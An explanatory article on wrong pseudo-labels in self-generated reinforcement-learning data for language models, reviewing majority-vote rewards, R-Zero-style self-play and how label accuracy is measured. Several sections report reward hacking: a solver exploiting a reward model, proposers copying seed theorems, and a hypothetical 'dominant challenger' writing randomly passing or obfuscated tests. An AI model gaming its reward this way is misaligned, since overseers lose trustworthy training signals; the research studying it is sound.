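# Wrong labels in self-generated training data for reinforcement learning

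## Pseudo-labels and how a model trains on its own answers

A pseudo-label is a model-generated answer that a training program treats as correct even though no person or trusted checker has verified it. Pseudo-labels let developers train a language model on questions that come without answers, and in the most self-contained systems the model writes the questions too. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and researchers call these errors, and the wrong rewards that result from them, label noise. The term is slightly misleading because it implies that the errors are random, when a single model's errors often lean in the same direction.

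Training a model on its own answers grew out of a shortage of reliable ones. Recent gains in mathematics and programming owe much to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training raises the probability of the attempts that earned a reward. This requires knowing which attempts deserve a reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) write that reliable answers take a great deal of human labour to produce, and that they become hard to get where models approach or pass human experts. A model's own answers, by contrast, require only computation.

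### Rewards from an answer key

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training models after their initial pre-training, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier practice scored each response with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a short program. For a grade-school word problem, the program extracts the final number in the response and compares it with a reference answer. The response gets a fixed positive reward if the two match and 0 otherwise. The team assembled roughly 30,000 prompts of this kind, all with true labels, and its 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of such word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding the reward model's scores to the program's gave worse results than using the program alone.

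The program tests whether a response agrees with the answer key, which is whatever the system uses to decide that an answer is correct. The code runs the same way if pseudo-labels replace the true answers.

A reward does not yet settle how far to change the model. Many experiments with self-generated labels use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of answers to the same question, the program scores them, and each answer receives an advantage:

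advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Every token (a word or word fragment) gets the advantage of the whole answer, so a correct step in an answer with a negative advantage also becomes less likely. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its estimate of the expected reward, so it doesn't need the second network of similar size that PPO, an older algorithm, uses for this.

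When rewards are either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If a share *p* of the group earns the reward, the mean is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1−*p*)). A rewarded answer then has advantage √((1−*p*)/*p*), and an unrewarded answer has advantage −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). A rewarded answer therefore has a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are rewarded.

If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, that reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. This happens when the model always succeeds or always fails. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these questions and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. This was the last of several changes added one at a time, and it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 42 to 50 points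 on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

### One question under two keys

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. It gives 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once, and the correct answer is 15. The training program doesn't have the correct answer, so it uses the majority vote (the most frequent sampled answer) as its pseudo-label, which here is 12.

| Answer | Times given | Advantage if the key is 12 (the vote) | Advantage if the key is 15 (the truth) |
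|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Under the vote, five of the eight answers earn 1, so the mean is 0.625, the standard deviation is 0.484, and each of those five gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77. Under the true key, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Switching from one key to the other flips the sign of the normalized reward for seven of the eight answers. The vote key also pushes 15 and 9 down by the same amount, although one is right.

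The update makes 12 more likely, so the next vote on the same question will probably be more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round. The problem can't be seen in a chart of the training reward. The average reward here is 0.625 under the false key and 0.25 under the true one, so the run with the false key looks better. The vote also discards whatever was good in the two solutions that reached 15. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this loss formally and notes that the correct answer is often not the most frequent one on complex reasoning tasks.

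*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. Eight answers are a small sample, and over many tries the model might produce 15 more often than 12. Alternatively, 12 may be its most common answer no matter how many samples are drawn. More samples help only in the first case. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among 9 samples picks the wrong answer about 27% of the time and a vote among 65 about 5%. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same two votes are wrong about 73% and 95% of the time. For *m* samples and accuracy *ρ*, the chance that the vote misses the model's more common answer is at most exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²), which shrinks fast as *m* grows. The votes alone do not show which case applies. Wang and colleagues point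 out that without outside supervision, a wrong but decisive majority can look highly reliable.

### From pseudo-labelling to majority-vote rewards

The idea is older than language models of this kind. In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a small set of labelled examples and a large set of unlabelled ones. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee proposed treating the class with the highest network output for each unlabelled example as its true label. Lee reasoned that confident predictions push the boundaries between classes into regions with few examples, where one would expect them to lie. *Pseudo-Label* took second prize in a 2013 workshop challenge.

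A network trained on its own predictions can learn its own mistakes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias. The network fits its incorrect predictions, grows more confident in them, and becomes harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, naive pseudo-labelling with 4,000 true labels gave an error of 11.40%. Training on blends of pairs of images, which reduces the network's confidence, lowered the error to 7.16%. With only 500 true labels, the error with blending was still 32.10%, and the team had to guarantee a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch. They also had to stop the network from putting every image in the same class, which it tends to do early in training, when most predictions are wrong, because that minimises the loss.

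When language models began training on reasoning they had written themselves, the answers still came from humans. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for each question, fine-tuned it on only the reasoning that reached the known answer, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. The model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. The labels in this loop are correct, but the reasoning can still be wrong, because a bad argument sometimes reaches the right option.

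In the same month, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the vote, but only as a way of answering questions. The model samples many lines of reasoning and reports the answer that most of them reach. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, then used the vote to create training data without a human answer key. They collected a 540-billion-parameter model's high-agreement answers and fine-tuned the model on them, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

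Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, made the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the method trains on the questions of a benchmark with their answers withheld. The recipe is short:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response that matches the label and 0 to the others.
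4. Keep 32 of the 64 responses, compute GRPO advantages and update the model.
5. When the question comes round again, hold a new vote with the updated model.

On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2%, but the same model slipped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A Llama model of similar size rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

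Two of their results are harder to square with the worked example above. On one benchmark, the trained model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the starting model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied the initial labels. Step 5 probably explains much of this, because a better model produces more accurate majority votes. Also, at the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of the total. A wrong label therefore matched few responses and correctly gave 0 to most of the rest. In the worked example with 12, 15 and 9, the errors bunch together and only one reward in eight is right.

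*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposed nearly the same reward a month after TTRL. All these methods rely on voting, which, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) explains, needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. To count votes among essays, one would first have to decide which essays mean the same thing.

### Where the labels come from

The vote is one of several sources of reward, which He et al. divide into intrinsic and external. An intrinsic reward is computed from the model's own outputs, while an external reward comes from something outside the model, such as a compiler or a document.

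Rewards based on votes are intrinsic, and so are rewards for confidence, which need no label. One version measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, another measures how low its entropy is, and a third uses the probability of the whole response. All three reward certainty on the assumption that answers the model is certain about tend to be correct.

Self-play is another intrinsic source of labels. One role, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. The proposer can supply the answer along with the question. If it got that answer by solving its own question, the label rests on a single attempt. The label is more reliable if the proposer starts from the answer and builds the question around it, for example by choosing the roots and then writing out the equation. Other self-play systems, such as R-Zero, take the label from a vote among the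 solver's answers.

Executed code is the standard external source of labels. He and colleagues stress that checking a solution is often quick and mechanical, while finding one may take a long search. For example, a closed-form integral is hard to find, but a program can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. The proof checker for the formal language Lean verifies in seconds a proof that might take a mathematician years to find. Retrieved or collected text is another source. A program can hide the next words of a document and reward the model for predicting them, or turn questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice items. These labels can be wrong if the document contains errors or the program extracts the answer incorrectly.

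A model judge doesn't fit neatly into the division between labels from outside and labels from the model itself. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used one 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both proposer and solver, with a separate reward model to score the responses. In some runs the self-play degenerated. With one particular reward model, the solver began answering most queries in Python, whether or not code was useful, because those answers scored well. The team added a second judge, a frozen copy of the original model that awarded up to seven points for qualities such as a clear instruction and a useful response. The solver had exploited the outside judge, and the fix came from the model itself. It therefore seems more useful to ask whether a source of labels can be right when the model is wrong, as a compiler can. A program that the model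 wrote and a compiler then ran is a mixed case, because running it shows what it outputs but not whether it computes what the question asked.

The division matters because training on intrinsic rewards often ends in collapse, a lasting loss of accuracy while the training reward stays high or rises. He and colleagues tested five intrinsic rewards and found early gains followed by collapse under nearly all the settings they tried.

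### Four faults and one deceptive dataset

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key for a sound question, such as a key that gives 12 when the correct answer is 15. Correcting the label fixes this fault, but it doesn't fix three others that can produce similar signs in a training run.

An ill-posed question has no single right answer, so no answer key can be correct. Human-written sets contain some of these questions. Zelikman and colleagues noted typos and fundamentally ambiguous questions in CommonsenseQA. Generated sets can contain much worse ones. In the self-play runs of Kuba and colleagues, the proposer received more reward when the solver scored lower. A sample prompt from iteration 1,000 refers to "these steps" for building a submarine that reaches 100 metres on the air in one scuba tank, but lists no steps. The only option is to discard such questions.

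A faulty checker can misjudge an answer even when the question and answer key are correct. Mathematical answers can be fractions, roots or formulas, and programs make mistakes when parsing them. *DAPO* avoided this problem by rewriting its questions so that every answer is an integer, asking for *a* + *b* + *c* where the original answer was (*a* + √*b*)/*c*. It also found that its default settings penalized every response that exceeded the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Leaving those responses out of the update raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 without changing any labels.

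The last fault is a dataset whose labels are all correct but which offers little to learn. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 queries each without examples, and estimated how many distinct kinds of query each set contained. The estimates for two of the more varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, were 12.0 and 11.1. Prompting with a human-written pool of instructions raised the figure to 29.1. Yu and colleagues also describe proposers that keep writing questions the solver has already mastered, so pass rates stay high while the gains shrink. In one of their self-training runs, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three iterations and then stalled or fell. They attribute this to accumulating label noise, which is plausible, but a set of questions the model had already mastered would make scores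 level off in much the same way.

These faults can occur together in a degenerate self-consistent dataset, a set of generated tasks and labels that agree with each other and with the model but are wrong, trivial, repetitive or ill-posed. Such data looks excellent when judged only by that agreement. In the invented example below, a model has written four questions and labelled each by a vote among eight answers.

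| Generated question | Key (votes) | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A shirt is reduced by 25%, then by a further 20%. What is the total reduction? | 45% (7 of 8) | The answer is 40% |
| A coat is reduced by 30%, then by a further 10%. What is the total reduction? | 40% (7 of 8) | The answer is 37%, and the question repeats the one above |
| A train travels to the next town at 60 km/h. How long does it take? | 2 hours (6 of 8) | The question gives no distance |
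| What is 7 + 5? | 12 (8 of 8) | Correct and trivial |

The model agrees with this key 28 times out of 32, or 87.5%. A solver that combines successive discounts correctly would get no reward on the first two rows. The only correct label belongs to the question with a unanimous vote, where every advantage is zero, so the whole update comes from the three questions with wrong labels. A rule that discards unanimous groups would remove the only correctly labeled row.

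## Generating questions and labelling them by majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that needs no questions or answers from people. It copies one base model into a proposer, called the challenger in the paper, and a solver, then trains the two separately. The proposer writes mathematics problems, because their short answers suit voting, and a majority vote among the solver's answers supplies the labels.

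### One iteration of R-Zero

1. Freeze the solver and train the proposer for five steps. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the proposer's reward depends on how many of the ten answers match the most frequent one.
2. Have the trained proposer write 8,000 candidate questions.
3. Sample ten answers to each candidate from the solver and take the majority vote as the pseudo-label.
4. Keep the question only if 3 to 7 of the ten answers match the vote. This range is the pass band.
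5. Train the solver for 15 steps with GRPO on the remaining questions, with the pseudo-labels as the answer key.

The next iteration starts from the updated proposer and solver. The proposer is prompted to write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to give its final answer. The loop labels the problem with the majority-vote answer instead of the proposer's.

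If *p* is the share of the ten answers that match the vote, the proposer's reward for the question is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|.

| Answers matching the vote | Proposer's reward | Kept for the solver? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | No |
| 9 of 10 | 0.2 | No |
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 of 10 | 0.4 | No |

A repetition penalty then lowers the reward of questions that resemble others in the same batch. The program compares wording with BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, and groups similar questions. Each question's reward drops by its group's share of the batch, so if a quarter of the batch are near-copies of one problem, each copy loses 0.25. The total reward can't fall below zero.

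Huang and colleagues motivate the peak at one half with earlier work showing that the KL divergence between the solver and the best possible policy is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*β*²), where *β* is a constant that controls regularization. This lower bound is largest at *p* = ½. The best possible policy is the one that earns the most reward, so if the label is wrong, it always gives the wrong answer. The bound holds whether the label is right or wrong, so a large value doesn't mean that moving toward that policy would make the solver more accurate.

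### What it means when half the answers agree

*p* would have a clear meaning if the answer key were correct. *SPICE* (2025) describes a self-play system whose proposer takes questions and answers from documents. Its reward also peaks at a 50% pass rate, which means that half of the solver's attempts match the document, whereas in R-Zero the same rate means only that half of the answers match each other.

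That split can come from a hard question, on which the solver sometimes gives the correct answer and sometimes makes one common error, or from a question with two readings. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) prints some questions that a loop of this kind generated. In one, a mayor gives each of 20 numbered houses "a unique color from a palette of 10 colors", with no two neighbours alike, and the solver must count the ways. The answer is 0 if "unique" means that no colour repeats, and 10 × 9¹⁹ if it means that each house gets a single colour. Five answers of each kind would earn the proposer 1.0, the same reward as for the best hard question.

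This argument rests on the formula, and Huang and colleagues ran no experiment to test it. By the same formula, a question that splits the solver evenly between two answers earns an average reward of 0.75 over many draws of ten answers. A hard question stops earning this once the solver learns to solve it, but an ambiguous one can keep earning it for as long as both readings seem equally natural, however good the solver becomes at mathematics.

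Another question from the same collection asks for the smallest *n* such that *n*² has twice as many divisors as *n*. No such *n* exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice a whole number is even, so any number that wins the vote is a false label. Li and colleagues describe the question as a straightforward divisibility condition, which suggests that readers can easily miss the flaw in such questions.

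Huang and colleagues argue that the pass band also serves as quality control, because very low agreement often points to an ambiguous or ill-posed question. That seems right when the answers scatter, but the band doesn't help with the question about the mayor's houses, where the answers fall into two large groups. The band also throws out questions with eight or more matching answers, whose labels should be the most reliable. Dropping the unanimous ones loses nothing, as they produce no GRPO update, but the vote is weak evidence for the labels of the questions that remain. A label can have only three votes, with the other seven answers against it. Even a 7 to 3 majority is weak evidence, since a solver that chose between two answers by tossing a coin would produce a split at least that wide about 34% of the time.

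The formula also gives the same reward for 3 and 7 matching answers out of 10. Three matches with a true answer key would mean that the question is difficult but the solver sometimes gets it right, whereas three matches with the majority answer mean that the solver has no settled answer.

### Gains, and which parts produced them

Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training and 49.1 after three iterations (another table in the paper has 49.9). Most of the gain, 5.5 of the 6.5 points, came in the first iteration. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 49.2 to 54.7, and OctoThinker-3B, which is derived from Llama, improved from 26.6 to 29.3.

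As a control, Huang and colleagues trained the 4B solver on questions from an untrained proposer. The solver reached only 45.0, so training the proposer clearly helped. It's less clear that the difficulty reward was responsible. When they removed the repetition penalty and kept the difficulty reward, the average was 45.8, barely above the control. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) added a reward that also peaks at one half to Absolute Zero, a self-play system that gets its labels by running code, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The paper concludes that R-Zero's gains came from its other components. The repetition penalty looks like a good candidate.

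Removing the pass band did less harm in mathematics, where the average fell to 47.4. On three general reasoning benchmarks, however, the average fell from 31.2 to 26.7, close to the untrained model's 26.3. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noisy data that probably included ambiguous questions. Another possible explanation is that, without the filter, unanimous questions waste part of each batch. The ablation removes both ends of the band at once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Other systems filter by agreement in different ways, with mixed results.

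### Harder questions, worse labels

To check the labels, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the three iterations and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The pseudo-labels were right 79% of the time in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. The solver from the first iteration scored 59.0% on the first set and 47.0% on the third.

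Some decline in label accuracy is likely because the reward favours questions on which half the solver's answers agree. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find problems that the solver still answers inconsistently. The majority vote was still more accurate than the solver ordinarily was. The solver from the third iteration scored 50.5% on the third set, where 63% of the labels were correct. A second audit, with Gemini as the judge, found lower label accuracy, at 71.0, 56.2 and 48.8% for the three sets. Both audits found a fall, but the measured accuracy depends heavily on the auditor.

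The labels were worse still when a single model both wrote and solved the questions. By Gemini's count, 63.4% were right in the first iteration and 32.6% in the third. The shared model's mathematics average peaked at 47.3 after one iteration and had fallen to 43.9 after four. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of overconfidence, in which a model that writes its own problems brings the same biases to solving them. Yet even after a fourth iteration in which about two thirds of the labels were wrong, the model scored slightly above its untrained 42.6, so a high error rate doesn't by itself wipe out the gains.

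### The later decline

Huang and colleagues followed Qwen models of three sizes for four iterations, and performance eventually fell at every size. Each cell below gives the average mathematics score and, in brackets, the share of labels in that iteration's data that Gemini judged correct.

| Iteration | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
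| 1 | 27.4 (70.6%) | 39.2 (69.4%) | 48.1 (71.0%) |
| 2 | 27.2 (53.4%) | 39.2 (55.2%) | 48.4 (56.2%) |
| 3 | 25.1 (50.8%) | 37.0 (52.2%) | 49.1 (48.8%) |
| 4 | 25.2 (44.0%) | 38.3 (45.2%) | 46.5 (42.2%) |

Huang and colleagues found no fixed label accuracy at which the decline begins, although label noise is the obvious suspected cause. They point out that the 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model peaked when only 48.8% were. The 0.6B model's peak is weak evidence, because its score fell by only a quarter of a point in the second iteration. The third iteration is stronger evidence, because all three models then had labels of about the same accuracy, yet the two smaller ones lost about two points while the largest gained 0.6. In the fourth, the 1.7B model regained more than a point even though its labels were less accurate than in the third.

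They suggest that training only on self-generated data may itself do damage, by reducing variety or amplifying the model's biases. This is plausible, but the figures don't rule out label noise as the cause, because a smaller model may tolerate less of it. Label accuracy is also a crude measure, because it doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic.

### How a proposer can earn its reward without teaching

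A proposer's reward can encourage a loss of variety. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyse these incentives in an appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. In their system, one model inserts bugs into real code repositories and then tries to repair them, and tests determine whether each repair worked. The model gets the highest reward for inserting a bug when only a few of the eight repair attempts succeed, and a penalty when none or all do.

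The best target for the proposer is therefore a low repair rate, but one high enough that at least one attempt usually succeeds. With the paper's settings, the expected reward for a bug that the solver repairs with probability *p* works out as

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

This peaks at *p* ≈ 0.26, though Wei and colleagues read a value of about 0.2 from their plot. Either way, the proposer earns the most when the solver succeeds at a particular rate, and the reward does not require the solver to improve.

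Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable proposer can hold the solver at the ideal success rate indefinitely, which makes their game unlike chess or Go, where a program that fully exploits the rules plays extremely well. They call one version of this proposer the dominant challenger. Its crudest method is a test that passes at random with the desired probability, whatever code the solver submits. Requiring deterministic tests doesn't prevent this, because the test can derive a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted code. If the designers fix the tests, the proposer can put the random failure into the program itself and obfuscate the code until the solver can't find it.

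This worry is theoretical so far. It requires a proposer that can write arbitrary code, and Wei and colleagues think even a superintelligent one might not find such strategies without some awareness of its setting. R-Zero's proposer writes only text, but an ambiguous question is a fair approximation of a random test, and the proposer needs no such awareness to write one. If ambiguous questions happen to get higher rewards, GRPO makes them more frequent.

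The tunnel-vision challenger requires even less freedom. It sticks to one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust, such as multiplying long numbers, and adds digits as the solver improves. It could also chain together tasks the solver can already do. If the solver gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of seven steps has a success rate of about 48%. When the solver reaches 97% per step, a chain of 23 brings the rate back to about 50%. The solver has become more accurate at one kind of task, while the challenger has collected nearly the full reward throughout without producing anything new.

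Wei and colleagues saw a mild form of this narrowing. With a plain prompt, the inserted bugs shrank to superficial one-line changes, and the solver learned little from them. They advise grounding the proposer in large and varied real data, and keeping self-play close to the behaviour its instructions first produced. The penalty for drifting from a reference model can help keep it close. Kuba and colleagues credit this penalty with discouraging meaningless adversarial text in their self-play, although some of their runs degenerated anyway.

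### Repetition that the penalty misses

Li and colleagues found something close to tunnel vision in R-Zero itself. They reran it on Qwen3-4B-Base for five iterations, and the mathematics average fell from 49.1 after the third to 42.9 after the fifth, almost exactly where the untrained model started. Meanwhile, the repetition penalty fell, so the questions appeared to be getting more varied.

The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse a successful problem from an earlier iteration without being penalised. It also compares wording, so it can miss the same problem phrased differently. Three of the generated questions ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, one beginning "Find the number of ways" and the others "How many ways". Another three ask for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and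 *n* + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and differ only in those numbers.

GPT-4o compared new questions with the closest earlier ones and classed 71% as duplicates at first and 84% later. It was instructed to be strict and count two problems as duplicates if they used the same technique or if it was in doubt, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

R-Diverse, their modified version of R-Zero, addresses both blind spots. A coding model first translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, so that chickens and rabbits become the same *x* and *y* as cars and motorcycles. A second model converts the program into a vector, and the similarity of two questions is the cosine between their vectors. The loop stores the vectors from all earlier iterations and penalizes a new question by

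½ × (highest similarity to any stored question − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity to all of them − 0.25)

with either bracket counting as zero if it is negative. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25. That is half of the maximum difficulty reward, which is 0.5 in this version. The solver also trains on a mixture in which 30% of the questions come from earlier iterations.

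With these changes, the 4B model kept improving for five iterations and reached 52.6. The 8B model reached 56.5, while the R-Zero run at that size peaked early and ended at 53.1. The share of duplicates found by the same strict judge fell from 59% to 53%. Removing both the memory penalty and the replayed questions lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, removing the program-based comparison lowered it by 2.1, and removing only the replayed questions lowered it by 1.4.

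R-Diverse still labels its questions by majority vote, and GPT-4o's answers indicate that the solver was right on only about half of each new set. Its scores nevertheless rise for five iterations, which supports the suspicion that repetition causes much of R-Zero's decline. But more accurate labels could also explain some of the improvement, because replayed questions keep their old labels, and in R-Zero the older labels were more accurate. Variety may also make label errors less harmful, since a proposer that keeps reusing a template the solver consistently gets wrong causes the solver to be trained on the same mistake repeatedly.

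The method does nothing about ill-posed questions. The coding model is instructed to infer the most likely intended problem when a question is flawed, and not to complain. A question with no answer can therefore get a sensible program, and the similarity measure treats it like any other question.

### Rewards from other solvers and from gradients

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) change the difficulty reward itself. They argue that a question can look easy because it suits one solver's biases, so they give the proposer an additional reward when three solvers disagree. This reward is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 for a two-to-one split, and 1 if all three differ, and it has half the weight of the original reward. After one additional iteration, the solver averaged 45.7 on three sets of competition-style problems, compared with 44.4 for R-Zero's first-iteration solver, but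 it lost 0.6 points on GSM8K. Two of the three solvers were the same model sampled at different temperatures, so the panel was less independent than three separate models would be. Solvers would probably also disagree on a question with two readings, so the additional reward would favour ambiguous questions.

*CompassPlay* (2026) measures more directly whether a task teaches anything useful. For each generated task with a verified solution, it computes the gradient of the solver's loss, which shows how training on that solution would change the model's parameters. It computes the same gradient for a set of reference problems that represent the skill the designers want, and rewards the proposer with the cosine between the two gradients. To a first approximation, a small training step on the task lowers the loss on the reference problems when the cosine is positive and raises it when the cosine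 is negative. Tasks that the solver always or never solves get no such reward.

The first test used coding tasks, with labels from running the code. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Over three runs, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4% on coding benchmarks, compared with 56.9% under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. On mathematics it averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.7%, though the mathematics results varied by about 3 points between runs. A single run that trained only the solver reached 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward added nothing to mathematics performance in this setting.

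In the second test, which used the proof checker Lean, the proposer learned to copy its source theorems. It wrote each new theorem from a seed theorem that the solver had already proved. The reference gradient came from the seed's proof, so copying the seed was the surest way to match the gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording between the new theorem and its seed brought the copy rate below 0.5%. With this correction, the solver proved as many target theorems in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150 the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 of 3,323 targets with the corrected reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Each reward was tested in a single run.

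*CompassPlay* used verified solutions in both tests. In a loop like R-Zero's, each task's gradient would instead come from a solution that agrees with the majority vote, and in R-Zero a third or more of those votes were wrong by the third iteration. Problems with trusted answers, such as the 32 in the coding test, would still provide a reliable gradient direction to compare against. Nobody has yet shown whether the gradients from wrongly labelled tasks differ enough from that direction for the reward to filter those tasks out.

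## Measuring how many labels are wrong

A team that trains on majority votes has no answer key, so to estimate how many labels are wrong, it has to get new answers to a sample of the questions. These can come from fresh votes by the same model, another model, a program that computes the answer, or people. Each source misses some errors. For example, fresh votes reveal labels that won by chance in a small number of votes, but not a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

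### Unlucky samples and wrong favourites

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.45 and the right answer with probability 0.40, and spreads the other 0.15 over many other answers. The wrong answer's lead over the right one grows by 0.05 votes per sample on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.92. Counting a tie as half, a normal approximation gives the probability that the wrong answer is ahead after *m* samples as Φ(0.054√*m*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

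| Samples | Chance of a wrong label | Same, if the right answer has 0.45 and the wrong one 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59% | 41% |
| 64 | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 4% |

The last column shows only the effect of small samples. In the middle column, the model's most probable answer is wrong, so accuracy falls from 40% for a single answer to about 4% for a vote among 1,000. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that whenever a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right one goes to zero as the number of samples increases.

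Wang and colleagues call these two parts of vote error finite-rollout variation and population-majority bias, and combine them in a formula for questions with two possible answers. Let *B* be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the chance that the vote misses the most probable answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

*B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*

This equals *V* when the model favors the correct answer and 1 − *V* when it favors a wrong one. Since *V* shrinks with more samples, the share of wrong labels in a dataset approaches the share of questions on which the model favors a wrong answer.

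A team can measure the error that comes from sampling without true answers, by repeating the vote on fresh samples and counting how many labels change. In the example, two votes of 16 samples each would disagree about 48% of the time. Two votes of 1,000 samples each would disagree only about 8% of the time, even though the labels they produce are almost always wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, with 16, 32 and 64 samples per question. With more samples, label accuracy fluctuated less and the model improved more steadily. They also trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where it started at 0.8% accuracy. In that run, label accuracy stayed near zero while the winning answer's share of the vote climbed towards 100%, and the model's accuracy ended at zero.

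The proposed correction, PC-Dr.DPO, addresses only the sampling part. It trains on pairs of responses, one that matches the vote and one that doesn't. When the vote is narrow, it puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks the way the vote does, which tends to make the update smaller. It also stores the responses to a question once they are unanimous, and trains on them again if a later vote contradicts them. Across five models and six benchmarks, it matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations, including two AIME 2025 runs in which all four methods collapsed. The weighting for narrow votes can't help when a wrong answer wins by a wide margin, and the stored responses can be wrong too.

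On hard questions, a model's most frequent answer often seems to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

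In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 recent competition problems to three stronger reasoning models. A majority vote among 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32 to 56%), so no rule for choosing among the samples could have corrected most of these errors. Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the voted answer if at least five agreed on a different one. This changed few answers, and requiring seven to agree changed none, so asking the labelling model again is a poor way to check its labels.

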